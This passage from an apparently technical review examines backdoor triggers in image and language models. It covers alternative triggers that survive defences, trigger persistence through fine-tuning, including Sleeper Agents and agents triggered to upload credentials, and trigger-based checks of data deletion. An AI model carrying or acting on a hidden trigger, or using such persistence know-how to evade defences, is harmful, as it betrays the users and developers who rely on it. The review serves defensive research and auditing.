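Yu's own method adds a check that replaces unusual-looking features in the network with an average of clean ones. Across four kinds of trigger, the attack's success rate fell to an average of 7.1%. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so the backdoor remains and would work again if the developer switched the check off. Someone who can only send inputs to the system and read its answers can't tell whether the backdoor has been removed or only suppressed.

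### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

Even a defence that changes the parameters can leave part of the backdoor in place. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that the original backdoor still exists in defended models and that a modified version of the trigger can activate it. Abad, Franch and colleagues asked in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) whether inputs that look quite different from the trigger can also activate the backdoor.

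They planted four kinds of trigger (a white patch, a blended picture, a warp and an input-dependent pattern) in two types of network, using three sets of photographs and poisoning 5% or 10% of the training images. For each network, they compared the average features μ of clean images with those of the same images with the trigger, and called the difference the backdoor direction:

d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / length of (μ_triggered − μ_clean)

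To check this direction, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 photographs along it in a network with the patch backdoor. Moving the features 60% as far as the trigger usually moves them raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to 90%, and moving them the full distance raised it to almost 100%.

They then searched for changes to each clean image x that would produce a similar shift. The search looks for a small change that maximises

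−(loss for the target label) + β × (features of x · d)

The first term rewards the target label and the second rewards features that point in the backdoor direction. Undefended ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave the altered images the target label at least 92% of the time. Abad and colleagues call these changes alternative triggers.

The main test was to repeat the search after a defence. One defence, NAD, fine-tunes the network to match the internal activity of a clean one. The other, BAN, fine-tunes it while disturbing its neurons. These are the success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

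| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-dependent | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Most of the original triggers now worked only about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The alternatives still worked 63% to 87% of the time, which is lower than the rate of over 90% given in the paper's introduction. Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger, as a defender who had reconstructed the trigger might do. This mostly stopped the original trigger from working, but alternatives often still worked.

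Their explanation is that a network reduces many input values to a smaller set of features. These networks reduce the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph to 512 features, so many different changes to the photograph can cause the same shift in the features. Fine-tuning may stop one pattern from causing that shift, while the shift itself still raises the last layer's score for the target label. They say in the abstract that they prove alternative triggers must exist, but their argument depends on assumptions about the network and is not a general proof.

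The experiments also leave open how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. Abad and colleagues calculated a separate change for each image with full access to the network, which is also how people make adversarial examples for clean networks. In a CIFAR-10 network with the patch backdoor, a search that ignored the backdoor direction and aimed only for the target label succeeded on 98.2% of images. The planted triggers work at about the chance rate in clean networks, but the study doesn't report how often the search succeeds there. Without that figure, readers can't tell from the success rates in the table how much of the backdoor survived. The features do shift in the backdoor direction, but the search optimizes for that shift.

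If a trigger stops working, that shows only that the model no longer gives the target label in response to that pattern, which can also happen through ordinary further training. To conclude that the backdoor is gone, a tester must compare the treated model with a retrained one. If the same search for alternative triggers succeeds much more often on the treated model, part of the backdoor probably remains. If it succeeds equally often on both, the alternatives may just be adversarial examples.

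## What further training does to a learned trigger

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned from poisoned examples, for instance to adapt it to a new task. The new data usually don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly contradict its link to the target label, but the link still tends to weaken. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, for example, the trigger success rate fell slowly. A tester can use this fall to measure how much the model has forgotten of what it learned from a known set of examples.

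### Drawing a forgetting curve

A tester draws the curve by saving copies of the model during the later training and measuring each copy's trigger success rate, T. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as persistence, which is T after the later training divided by T before it.

This ratio is misleading when the base rate b is well above zero. Suppose a digit reader's trigger success rate falls from 100% to 10%, and a network that never saw the poisoned examples also scores 10%. The persistence is 10%, although no measurable effect is left. Subtracting the base rate corrects this:

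share of the effect left after t steps = (T(t) − b) / (T(0) − b)

In the example, the share is (10 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.

The tester also has to track clean accuracy, because a model that is getting worse in general may stop responding to the trigger too. Cui and colleagues saw both happen in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They had optimised its trigger to survive further training. After they trained the model on mathematics and programming, its accuracy on reviews had dropped from 94% to 81%, and the trigger success rate from 100% to 67%. When they mixed clean reviews into the new data, accuracy was 88% and the trigger still worked every time. The trigger success rate therefore probably fell partly because the model was forgetting the review task as a whole.

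### From US signs to Swedish signs

The BadNets paper reports one early measurement of how further training affects a learned trigger. Gu and colleagues considered a user who downloads a network for US traffic signs, unaware of its backdoor, and adapts it to Swedish signs, which have five classes instead of three. The user leaves the convolutional layers unchanged, enlarges the output layer, and trains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. They did this with a backdoored US network and with one trained only on clean data. They tested whether the trigger reduced accuracy on Swedish signs, not whether it produced a particular target label.

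On average, the honest network was right on 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of signs with the trigger. The BadNet was right on 74.9% and 61.6%. The table shows how much the trigger changed each network's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Type of Swedish sign | Change, honest network | Change, BadNet | Extra loss in the BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.4 | −11.6 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | −4.8 | −22.3 | 17.5 |
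| Prohibitory | −4.3 | −8.3 | 4.0 |
| Warning | −17.3 | −22.6 | 5.3 |
| Other | −2.4 | −17.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | −2.5 | −13.3 | 10.8 |

The trigger also lowers the honest network's accuracy, so only about 10.8 points of the BadNet's average accuracy loss are due to the backdoor. On warning signs, most of the loss is not caused by poisoning.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an average drop of 25% when the trigger is present. That figure comes from a network in which Gu and colleagues strengthened the trigger neurons by multiplying their input weights by 20. This network was right on 68.3% of clean signs and 45.1% of signs with the trigger. They don't show the calculation, but 25 points is the gap between 45.1% and the honest network's 70.2% on triggered signs. Without the strengthening, that gap is 8.6 points. Only someone who controls the released parameters can strengthen a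 trigger this way, so a person who only contributes marked photographs should expect the smaller effect.

A learned trigger is more likely to survive further training if the convolutional layers are frozen. The neurons that detect the trigger are in the last of these layers, and Gu and colleagues found that they still became active on Swedish signs with the trigger. However, the user replaces the weights that connected these neurons to an answer with new, random ones. Training on clean Swedish signs hardly changes the new weights, because these signs leave the neurons inactive. The weights probably stay close to their random starting values, so a triggered sign adds a random disturbance to the later layers. This would explain why the network makes more mistakes on triggered signs. It also means that the attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the network gives.

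Training all the layers can change the detector too, but it doesn't always remove the backdoor. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes ordinary fine-tuning as moderately effective against backdoors in image models. It adds that fine-tuning is difficult with little clean data and fails against strong attacks such as blended triggers.

### Fine-tuning language models

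In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that made a language model write vulnerable code. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training meant to make the model safe. In one configuration, the model wrote vulnerable code slightly more often when triggered after such training, though this may have been noise.

In newer experiments, simple triggers have been much less durable. Cui and colleagues added a fixed string of rare tokens to film reviews and trained three small models to answer them with a refusal. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews:

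| Model | Trigger success before | Trigger success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in all three models, so general damage to the models can't explain the loss. After more training on mathematics and programming, the rate was 2% in the LLaMA model and still 0% in the larger Qwen model. The trigger that worked best at the start also lasted longest, but the triggers differed in length and were learned by different models, so the cause is unclear.

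Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through two stages of training in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The models worked as software agents. When the code they were reading contained a trigger comment, they issued a command to upload a credentials file to an attacker's address. The later training consisted of 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean examples of agents at work, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems.

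| Parameters | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the response to the trigger, although the response rate rose and fell during training. Reinforcement learning barely changed what was left, but it was also much shorter than the fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show that it preserves a backdoor better than the same amount of fine-tuning would. With the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's response rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that is a difference of six prompts in 100 and could be chance.

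Even 7% is informative to a tester, because none of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger produced the command during reinforcement learning. The 30-billion-parameter model is a less convincing example of ordinary use, because planting the backdoor had already reduced the share of test problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### When clean updates weaken the link

Zhan and colleagues explain the fall with an approximation for a single update. Let G_trigger be the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs paired with the planted response, G_clean the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η the learning rate. Then

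trigger loss after the update ≈ trigger loss before − η × (G_trigger · G_clean)

Training on clean data strengthens the backdoor if the product of the two gradients is positive and weakens it if the product is negative. If the product is zero, the backdoor stays the same, to a first approximation. In all three models the product was negative before fine-tuning began. After rescaling, it was closest to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model, which also kept the highest success rate. But that model started with the strongest link between trigger and command, which could explain the result equally well.

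The trigger success rate can hide differences in how strongly models learned the trigger before fine-tuning, because it can't exceed 100%. Two models may both give the planted response every time, even though one assigns it a much higher probability. Zhan and colleagues made versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed in this strength and had gradient products near zero. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 23% for the weakest versions and up to 95% for the strongest. A tester who can read the model's probabilities may see the trigger's effect weaken well before the success rate falls.

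The approximation covers only one update, and the gradients change during training. Cui and colleagues also measured how well the two gradients agreed, and found a positive similarity of 0.20 for a simple trigger, even though its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. They compared gradients with respect to the last layer's activity, not the parameters, so their result doesn't contradict the formula, but it shows that a trigger can weaken even when this measure is positive.

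### Training away one trigger and losing others

A developer who finds a trigger can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how this affects triggers the developer doesn't know about. Their six models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each contained eight backdoors. Every trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors made the model continue in French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write one of two fixed sentences, or write everything in capitals or lower case.

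To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger in 1% of the texts, or about 205 examples at 1,024 texts per step, and kept the normal continuation. The other seven triggers did not appear. As a control, they trained each model for 20 steps on text without any triggers, which had no effect on the success rates.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either the backdoor for capitals or the one for lower case. Removing the backdoor for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant and still worked nearly every time after Bouger and colleagues had removed backdoors of other kinds, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

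The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later, including the lower-case backdoor. In the larger model, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

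Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they measured how far each removal shifted the activity of every attention head and other main component on triggered text, then added up the differences between two removals. Smaller differences went with lower success rates, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is weaker support than it looks, because the measure compares the sizes of the shifts but not their directions, and because once a trigger has stopped working for any reason, the model's activity on triggered text will probably resemble its activity after a deliberate removal.

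The shared format of the triggers could explain part of the transfer, since a model might learn to ignore any three odd words in a row. Bouger and colleagues tried one different format, using a row of ten owl emojis as the trigger for the positive tone. Removing the emoji backdoor still had a noticeable effect on the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They tested only this pair, so it is still unclear how much the format matters.

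They propose that developers plant their own triggers and train them away, to suppress any that an attacker has added. If this works in practice, it could also stop a contributor's marker from working without removing whatever else the model learned from the marked data. The control run lasted only 20 steps, compared with 3,000 updates in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, so it doesn't show that clean training leaves triggers intact.

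### Influence that shows up later

The success rate at one moment may not be the final one, because part of the influence of recent examples is outside the model's parameters. Common optimisers such as AdamW keep a running average of the gradients, called the first moment, and use it in each update. With a typical setting,

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current gradient

so an example goes on affecting the parameters for some time after the model last trained on it.

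Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied this effect without triggers. The experiments used lists of numbers written by a model that preferred owls. Other models can pick up the preference from such lists, even though the lists never mention owls. Xu trained one copy of a small Qwen model on these lists and another on neutral lists, then copied only the first moment from the first model's optimiser to the second's. This left the second model's parameters and answers unchanged. After further training without the owl lists, its parameters and internal activity began to change, and the differences grew with each update. Copying both the first moment and the parameters reproduced nearly the whole effect of the owl lists, but copying the parameters alone did not.

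The later training data determined what effect the stored influence had. Xu continued training from the same point in three ways, two of which were designed to have opposite effects. The score for preferring owls differed from that of matched models trained on neutral lists by an average of −0.66, +0.01 and +0.66. With ordinary data in random orders, 29 of the 42 average effects were positive and 13 were negative.

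If this also holds for triggers, a forgetting curve could rise or fall just after the last poisoned example, so a tester should take several readings. At a factor of 0.9, however, a gradient's contribution to the running average shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 updates, and a developer who starts the next stage with a fresh optimiser discards the average entirely. Xu followed the different continuations for at most 16 updates, so the experiments provide little evidence about the thousands of updates in a typical fine-tuning run.

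### Three explanations for a falling curve

A forgetting curve shows that the model's response to the trigger has weakened, but not what remains inside the model. Further training may have erased the link between the trigger and the response by overwriting the weights that carried it.

Further training can also suppress the trigger's effect near the output, so that the trigger still raises the target label's score but other labels now score higher. Suppose a bright corner adds 8 to the simplified digit reader's score for "7", and the pen strokes of a 3 put "3" ahead of "7" by 5. The network answers "7" by a margin of 3. Clean digits have dark corners, so training on more of them doesn't change the corner pixel's weight, but it might increase the lead from the strokes to 9. The network would then answer "3", although the corner still adds 8.

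The third possibility is drift. Later layers respond to a pattern of activity that the trigger causes in earlier layers. If further training changes the earlier layers, the trigger may cause a different pattern, which the later layers don't respond to.

Brief retraining on a few poisoned examples can reveal whether part of the link remains. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this on image classifiers after several defences had brought the trigger success rate close to zero. They retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images. Fewer than 1% as many poisoned images were included as had been used to plant the backdoor, which means fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The success rate rose again after every defence, by an average of about 82 percentage points for a pruning method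 and 85 for a fine-tuning method. It stayed low in clean networks, a comparison that is needed because any network would learn the trigger from enough poisoned examples.

The rate also stayed low in networks that had trained on triggered images with their correct labels. Those networks had seen the trigger and learned to ignore it, so a slow return doesn't prove that a model resembles one retrained without the poisoned data.

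A fast return makes complete overwriting unlikely, but it is compatible with both suppression and drift. To tell these two apart, a tester needs to examine the network's internal activity. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* measures how similar the activity of trigger-related neurons is before and after a defence. The original backdoored network scores 1 and a clean one scores 0. Scores stayed high in defended networks even when the trigger almost never worked. But the score is an average over all layers, so it doesn't show whether the change is near the output. The underlying similarity measure also ignores rotations of the features, so a high score doesn't rule out drift.

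One of Xu's experiments with digit classifiers suggests a better test for drift. Xu altered the training signal so that the network stored information in different directions of its internal activity. The fixed output layer became less accurate, but a simple classifier trained on the same activity still did well. Rotating the features back into alignment with the output layer restored its accuracy.

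A tester who has kept the original backdoored network could apply the same idea to a trigger by feeding the further-trained network's features into the original's last layers. If the target label comes back, the likely cause of the fall in the trigger's success rate is suppression near the output. If the label comes back only after the tester rotates the features to match the original's on clean images, the cause is probably drift. If neither step restores the label, and the network relearns the trigger no faster than a clean network does, overwriting is the best explanation. More than one of these causes may be at work.

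Someone who can only query the model can't run these tests. They could search for altered inputs that bring the response back, but Min and colleagues found that the inputs from such a search also fooled clean networks unless the search explicitly penalised this.

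## Using triggers to check whether data was deleted

People who ask a company to remove their data from a model can usually only query the model to check whether it did. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives them a right to have their data erased, but the company rarely shows them its training data or the model's parameters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a company can save computing costs and keep a more accurate model by only pretending to comply. Testing the model on one's own photographs reveals little about whether they were deleted, because the model would probably classify most of them correctly either way.

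### A private trigger and a private label

Sommer and colleagues proposed in 2020 that users mark their data with a trigger before handing it over. The test has six steps:

1. The user picks a trigger and a target label at random and keeps both secret. For a photograph, the trigger is four pixels. For a news article, it is four chosen words at four positions among the last 15.
2. The user puts the trigger on a share of their own examples, changes the labels of those examples to the target label, and uploads everything.
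3. Once the company has trained the model, the user sends it new inputs with the trigger and counts how often the target label comes back. This gives an estimate of p, the trigger success rate while the data is in the model.
4. The user also estimates q, the success rate to expect after deletion, which is the base rate. They can try the trigger on the model before uploading anything, or later try a fresh trigger that the model has never seen.
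5. The user asks the company to delete their data.
6. When the company reports that it has done so, the user sends n new inputs with the trigger and counts the hits, meaning the answers that match the target label.

The test can end at the third step. If p is close to q, either the model didn't learn the trigger or the company never trained on the data, so a low success rate after the request wouldn't show that the company had deleted anything. The test also checks only the model, so a company could pass it and still have the photographs on a disk.

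### False accusations and misses

A few hits don't prove that the company kept the data, since even a model that never saw the data sometimes returns the target label. The user therefore assumes that the company deleted the data unless there are at least t hits. Under this rule, α is the probability of accusing a company that did delete the data, and β is the probability of missing one that didn't.

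If every query returns the target label with the same probability r, independently of the others, then

P(exactly k hits) = C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. The probability r is q if the company deleted the data and p if it kept them. The two error rates are therefore

α = P(t or more hits), with r = q

β = P(fewer than t hits), with r = p

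Suppose the user sends five queries, with q = 0.1 and p = 0.8. The possible results have these probabilities:

| Hits | If the company deleted the data | If the company kept the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.05% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 32.81% | 0.64% |
| 2 | 7.29% | 5.12% |
| 3 | 0.81% | 20.48% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 40.96% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 32.77% |

With five queries, a user who accuses the company at three or more hits makes a false accusation 0.86% of the time and misses a cheating company 5.8% of the time. Requiring four hits cuts false accusations to 0.05% but raises the miss rate to 26%.

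More queries reduce both the false accusation rate and the miss rate. With 30 queries and a threshold of ten hits, the false accusation rate is again about 0.05%, but the miss rate is below one in 200 million. The user first chooses an acceptable false accusation rate, then takes the lowest threshold that meets it and calculates the miss rate. Because p and q are estimated from a limited number of queries, a careful user would put a slightly lower p and a slightly higher q into the formulas. The true miss rate should then be no worse than the calculated one.

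### Results with 30 queries

The 2020 version of the study used five datasets, and the published version, *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), added a sixth. In the main experiments, 5% of users marked half of their examples, each test used 30 queries, and the limit on false accusations was 0.1%.

The CIFAR-10 experiments divided the photographs among 500 imaginary users, with 120 each, and left a fifth of the users out of training. The value of q was measured with the excluded users' triggers. No data was removed from a trained model, so q describes perfect deletion. Each user who took part in the test had about 48 marked photographs in a training set of 38,400.

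| Dataset | Classes | p | q | Hits needed to accuse | Calculated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 9 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| AG News | 4 | 95.64% | 26.49% | 17 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20News | 20 | 75.43% | 4.54% | 7 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The marking lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset. For comparison, Sommer and colleagues calculated that with 30 unmarked examples and the same limit on false accusations, membership inference would miss a cheating company 94.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% of the time on EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits.

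The miss rate of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ is unrealistically low because it is calculated from the average p and q, as if every user's trigger worked equally well. The model learns some triggers better than others, and extra queries don't help a user whose trigger it hardly learned. When Sommer and colleagues accounted for these differences, the miss rate for a single user was 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and 8.1% on AG News. Pooling results from two users reduced the CIFAR-10 miss rate to 0.1%, and pooling results from three reduced it to below 0.001%.

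The limit on false accusations has the same weakness. For a few users whose data had never been in the model, the model still often returned the target label. Sommer and colleagues think that somebody else had a similar trigger with the same label. Such a user would accuse an honest company no matter how many queries they sent. They can detect the clash by trying the trigger before uploading, if the other person's data is already in the model, but not by estimating q with a fresh trigger. Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results, or that each user plant several triggers with different labels and count only the least successful one.

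### Defences, partial deletion and later training

A backdoor defence can weaken the signal even when no data has been deleted. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse lowered p to 75.90%, NAD to 74.94%, and SPECTRE, which filters suspicious examples out of the training data, to 59.41%. Because q stayed between 7% and 11%, the calculated miss rate with 30 queries was still below 0.03%.

These defences had to deal with many users' triggers at once, and they did worse as more users marked their data. Defences can be much more effective. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, NAD reduced the planted triggers' success rate to about chance, so this test would indicate that the data had been deleted. Sommer and colleagues reply that a user would notice such a defence, because p would be low before the deletion request, and could then look for a stealthier trigger. That is true only if the company defends its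 model from the start. If it applies the defence after the request, the user sees the same fall in the success rate as after a real deletion.

Differential privacy, which limits each example's effect on training by clipping gradients and adding noise to them, also weakens triggers. With differentially private training on EMNIST, 30 users who worked together on their backdoor got a success rate of 51.7% and a miss rate of 1%. The weaker signal matters less here because differential privacy is already meant to keep each person's influence on the model small.

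Companies can also comply only in part. *TruVRF* (Zhou, Fu and Dai, 2024) describes three types of dishonest server. A neglecting server ignores the request, a lazy server deletes only some of the data, and a deceiving server deletes the same number of other examples from the same class. A trigger should expose the neglecting and deceiving servers, because the marked examples are still in the model. The lazy server is harder to catch. When Sommer and colleagues left half of the marked CIFAR-10 photographs out of training, the trigger success rate was still 80.55%. When they left out 70%, it dropped to 25.15% and the miss rate rose to 80%. A company could therefore keep 30% of the marked photographs and usually pass the check.

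The test doesn't work for people with little data. In an EMNIST experiment where only one user marked data, 50 marked digits gave a success rate of 48.3% and a miss rate of 3%. With 100 marked digits, the success rate was 77.5% and the miss rate about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Someone who has given a company a dozen photographs would have to work with other users or create more examples for the test.

Later training can overwrite a trigger too. Sommer and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers for four more epochs on 3,840 new photographs, a tenth of the original number, and p fell only slightly. This was a mild test compared with the 3,000 fine-tuning updates that removed most of the response in Zhan and colleagues' software agents. Users should measure p shortly before the request and run the test soon after it, because ordinary updates can also lower p. They can also keep uploading marked examples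 to refresh the trigger.

Finally, the company must not know who is asking. Otherwise it could use a model trained without a person's data to answer anyone who had requested deletion, and use the full model for everyone else. Sommer and colleagues suggest anonymous connections such as the Tor network, or cooperation between users if the service requires an account. But anonymity hides only the sender, and the trigger is still visible in every query and in the marked examples that the user asked the company to delete.

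### What a pass says about unmarked data

A user who marked half of their photographs with a trigger wants all of them deleted, but the test checks only the marked half. A company that recognised the marked photographs could delete those and keep the others.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, argue that trigger tests don't show whether a model has forgotten genuine examples, even when nobody cheats in this way. They report that approximate unlearning reduces accuracy on the marked examples much faster than on genuine ones. A trigger success rate of zero may therefore mean only that adjusting the model broke the link between the trigger pattern and the label.

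The argument is weaker when the company retrains from scratch, because it would then normally drop all of a user's records together. Wang and colleagues accept trigger tests for that case. An audit can also avoid part of the problem. Sommer and colleagues imagine the US Federal Trade Commission recruiting people to send marked photographs to a face-recognition company such as Clearview AI and later request their deletion. If the company can't distinguish the recruits from its other users, removing their data is evidence that it honours requests in general. This depends on the marked photographs looking ordinary, and a wrong label could give them away.

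Trigger-based checks don't help people whose data has already been released. As Zhou, Fu and Dai point out, nobody can add a trigger to photographs after releasing them.

### Companies that set out to deceive

Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked whether a company could fake a deletion and still pass the trigger test. In one of their methods, the company retrains without the deleted data but selects the remaining examples so that the training resembles the original run. On all three image datasets they tried, the trigger test would accept the result at least 99.7% of the time, about as often as honest retraining. The other method is faster and derives the new model from records of the original training. The trigger test detected this method with a miss rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

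It is doubtful that the method that passed kept much of the deleted data's influence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues deleted a random tenth of each dataset and measured how well the models classified the deleted images, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing images that belong to a class and wrongly assigning others to it. On CIFAR-10, the original model scored 100%, an honestly retrained one 83.6%, and two versions of the deceptive method 83.8% and 82.4%. The clearest sign of retained information was on MNIST, where one version scored 98.2%, compared with 96.4% for honest retraining. The deceptive method also took slightly longer than honest retraining, so it would not save a company computing costs.

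The company did retrain without the data, so whether it cheated depends on what deletion means. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. On this view, a company can show that it used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny, but no test of the finished model can establish that the company unlearned the data. A trigger test can still provide evidence that it didn't, if the model continues to give the target label when the trigger is present.

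A more direct deception leaves what the model has learned in place and changes only its answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two versions of this and tried them on three tests that judge deletion by a model's outputs, none of which was a trigger test. The fake deletion passed 97.0% of the time on average when the request was for a whole class, and 97.7% of the time when it was for individual examples. The 97.7% figure doesn't apply to trigger tests, because the method for individual examples recognises only the exact examples in the request and a trigger test uses new inputs. But a company could still try to deceive a trigger test by changing the model's answers, since it supplies all of them.

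### Successors to the test

*Verifying in the Dark* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses invisible triggers, which should make it harder for a company to pick out the marked examples. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, making the triggers invisible weakens the test somewhat. An invisible trigger also doesn't by itself hide a wrong label.

*Really Unlearned?* (2024) assumes an untrusted company that may fine-tune its model to get past existing tests. Its method, IndirectVerify, uses pairs of examples. The user asks the company to delete one example, then checks the model's answer to the other, which depends on whether the first was in the training set. A company that suppresses the model's response to the example it was asked to delete would therefore not be targeting the response that the user checks.

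Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose self-supervised model seeding, which tries to connect the mark with the genuine data. The user blends a faint personal pattern, the seed, into each example and leaves the label unchanged. Because the label is unchanged, training the model to predict it does little to make the model learn the seed, so the company must also train the model to reconstruct its input. The user trains a small classifier to recognise the seed and applies it to the reconstructions. If the seed no longer appears in them after the deletion request, the user concludes that the model has forgotten the example.

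On CIFAR-10, the classifier found the seed in 97.67% of the reconstructions before deletion and in none after the company retrained its model without the seeded examples. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the figures were 95.38% and 2.05%. An older trigger test in the same comparison still found its trigger nearly every time after the retraining. This seems to be because the retraining in this experiment removed genuine examples but not the separate ones that carried the trigger. A real user would ask the company to delete both.

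Seeding also requires a lot from the company. Wang, Zhang and colleagues assume that the company trains honestly and cheats only on deletion. The extra task made training 38% to 43% slower than it was without any verification, and the company still supplies the reconstructions. By contrast, Sommer and colleagues' test requires no change to the company's training and uses only the labels that the model returns.

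Other methods examine the model's internals instead of relying on marks in the data. Zhou, Fu and Dai compare how sensitive the model's parameters are to the data before and after the request. Their checks of whether the company deleted the right class and the right examples were correct more than 90% of the time on average. Zhou, Zhu and Liu compare the network's internal activity on the deleted examples with its activity on similar retained ones. Their method was correct for 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of individual deletions, and it rejected more than 99% of the fake deletions they created. It needs both the old and new models, running in an environment that reports their activity faithfully. An auditor with legal powers might get this access, but an ordinary user wouldn't.

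*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these methods, warns that a company could publish only the test results that suit it. The survey cites work in which a model passed one test of deletion and failed another. Users who plant their own triggers can at least decide what to test and when.

Sommer and colleagues suggest that an honest company could also plant triggers in its own training data, to find bugs in its deletion software or to measure how well a method of approximate unlearning works. The company knows which examples carry the trigger and has full access to the model, so it doesn't need secrecy or anonymous queries.

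## Using triggers to test unlearning algorithms

Unlike a user who checks a deletion request, a company that plants triggers to test its own unlearning algorithm can also train a second model without the poisoned examples and compare the two models.

### Poison, train, unlearn, compare

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the test in four steps:

1. Poison a small share of the training set.
2. Train a model on the whole set and measure the effect of the poison.
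3. Run the unlearning algorithm with exactly the poisoned examples as the forget set.
4. Measure the effect again and compare it with the effect in a retrained model.

For a trigger, the result is the difference between two success rates:

remaining effect = T(unlearned model) − T(retrained model)

Suppose the digit reader classifies 99% of triggered digits as a 7 before unlearning and 40% afterwards, while a network retrained without the poisoned examples does so 10% of the time. The poisoned examples raised the rate by 89 percentage points, and the algorithm removed 59 of them. A rate of 0% would also fail to match the retrained network's 10%. The tester also has to compare the two networks' accuracy on clean digits.

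### Eight algorithms and four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight algorithms:

- Gradient descent simply continues training on the retain set. Noisy gradient descent does the same but adds random noise to each update.
- Gradient ascent changes the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the retain set.
- CFk continues training on the retain set but changes only the last k layers. EUk resets those layers and trains them from scratch.
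- SCRUB trains the model as a student of the original, which it should imitate on the retain set but not on the forget set.
- SSD shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data.

Each unlearning algorithm could use up to a tenth of the compute of the original training. This allowed up to ten epochs for a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 epochs, and one epoch for GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews for ten epochs. The researchers call this budget generous because a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money. They usually poisoned 1.5% of the training examples, which is 750 photographs or 375 reviews.

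Only the attack on the language model uses a trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose a word, such as "Disney", and changed the answers that followed the training reviews containing it. They then counted how often the model gave the sentiment they wanted for test reviews with that word.

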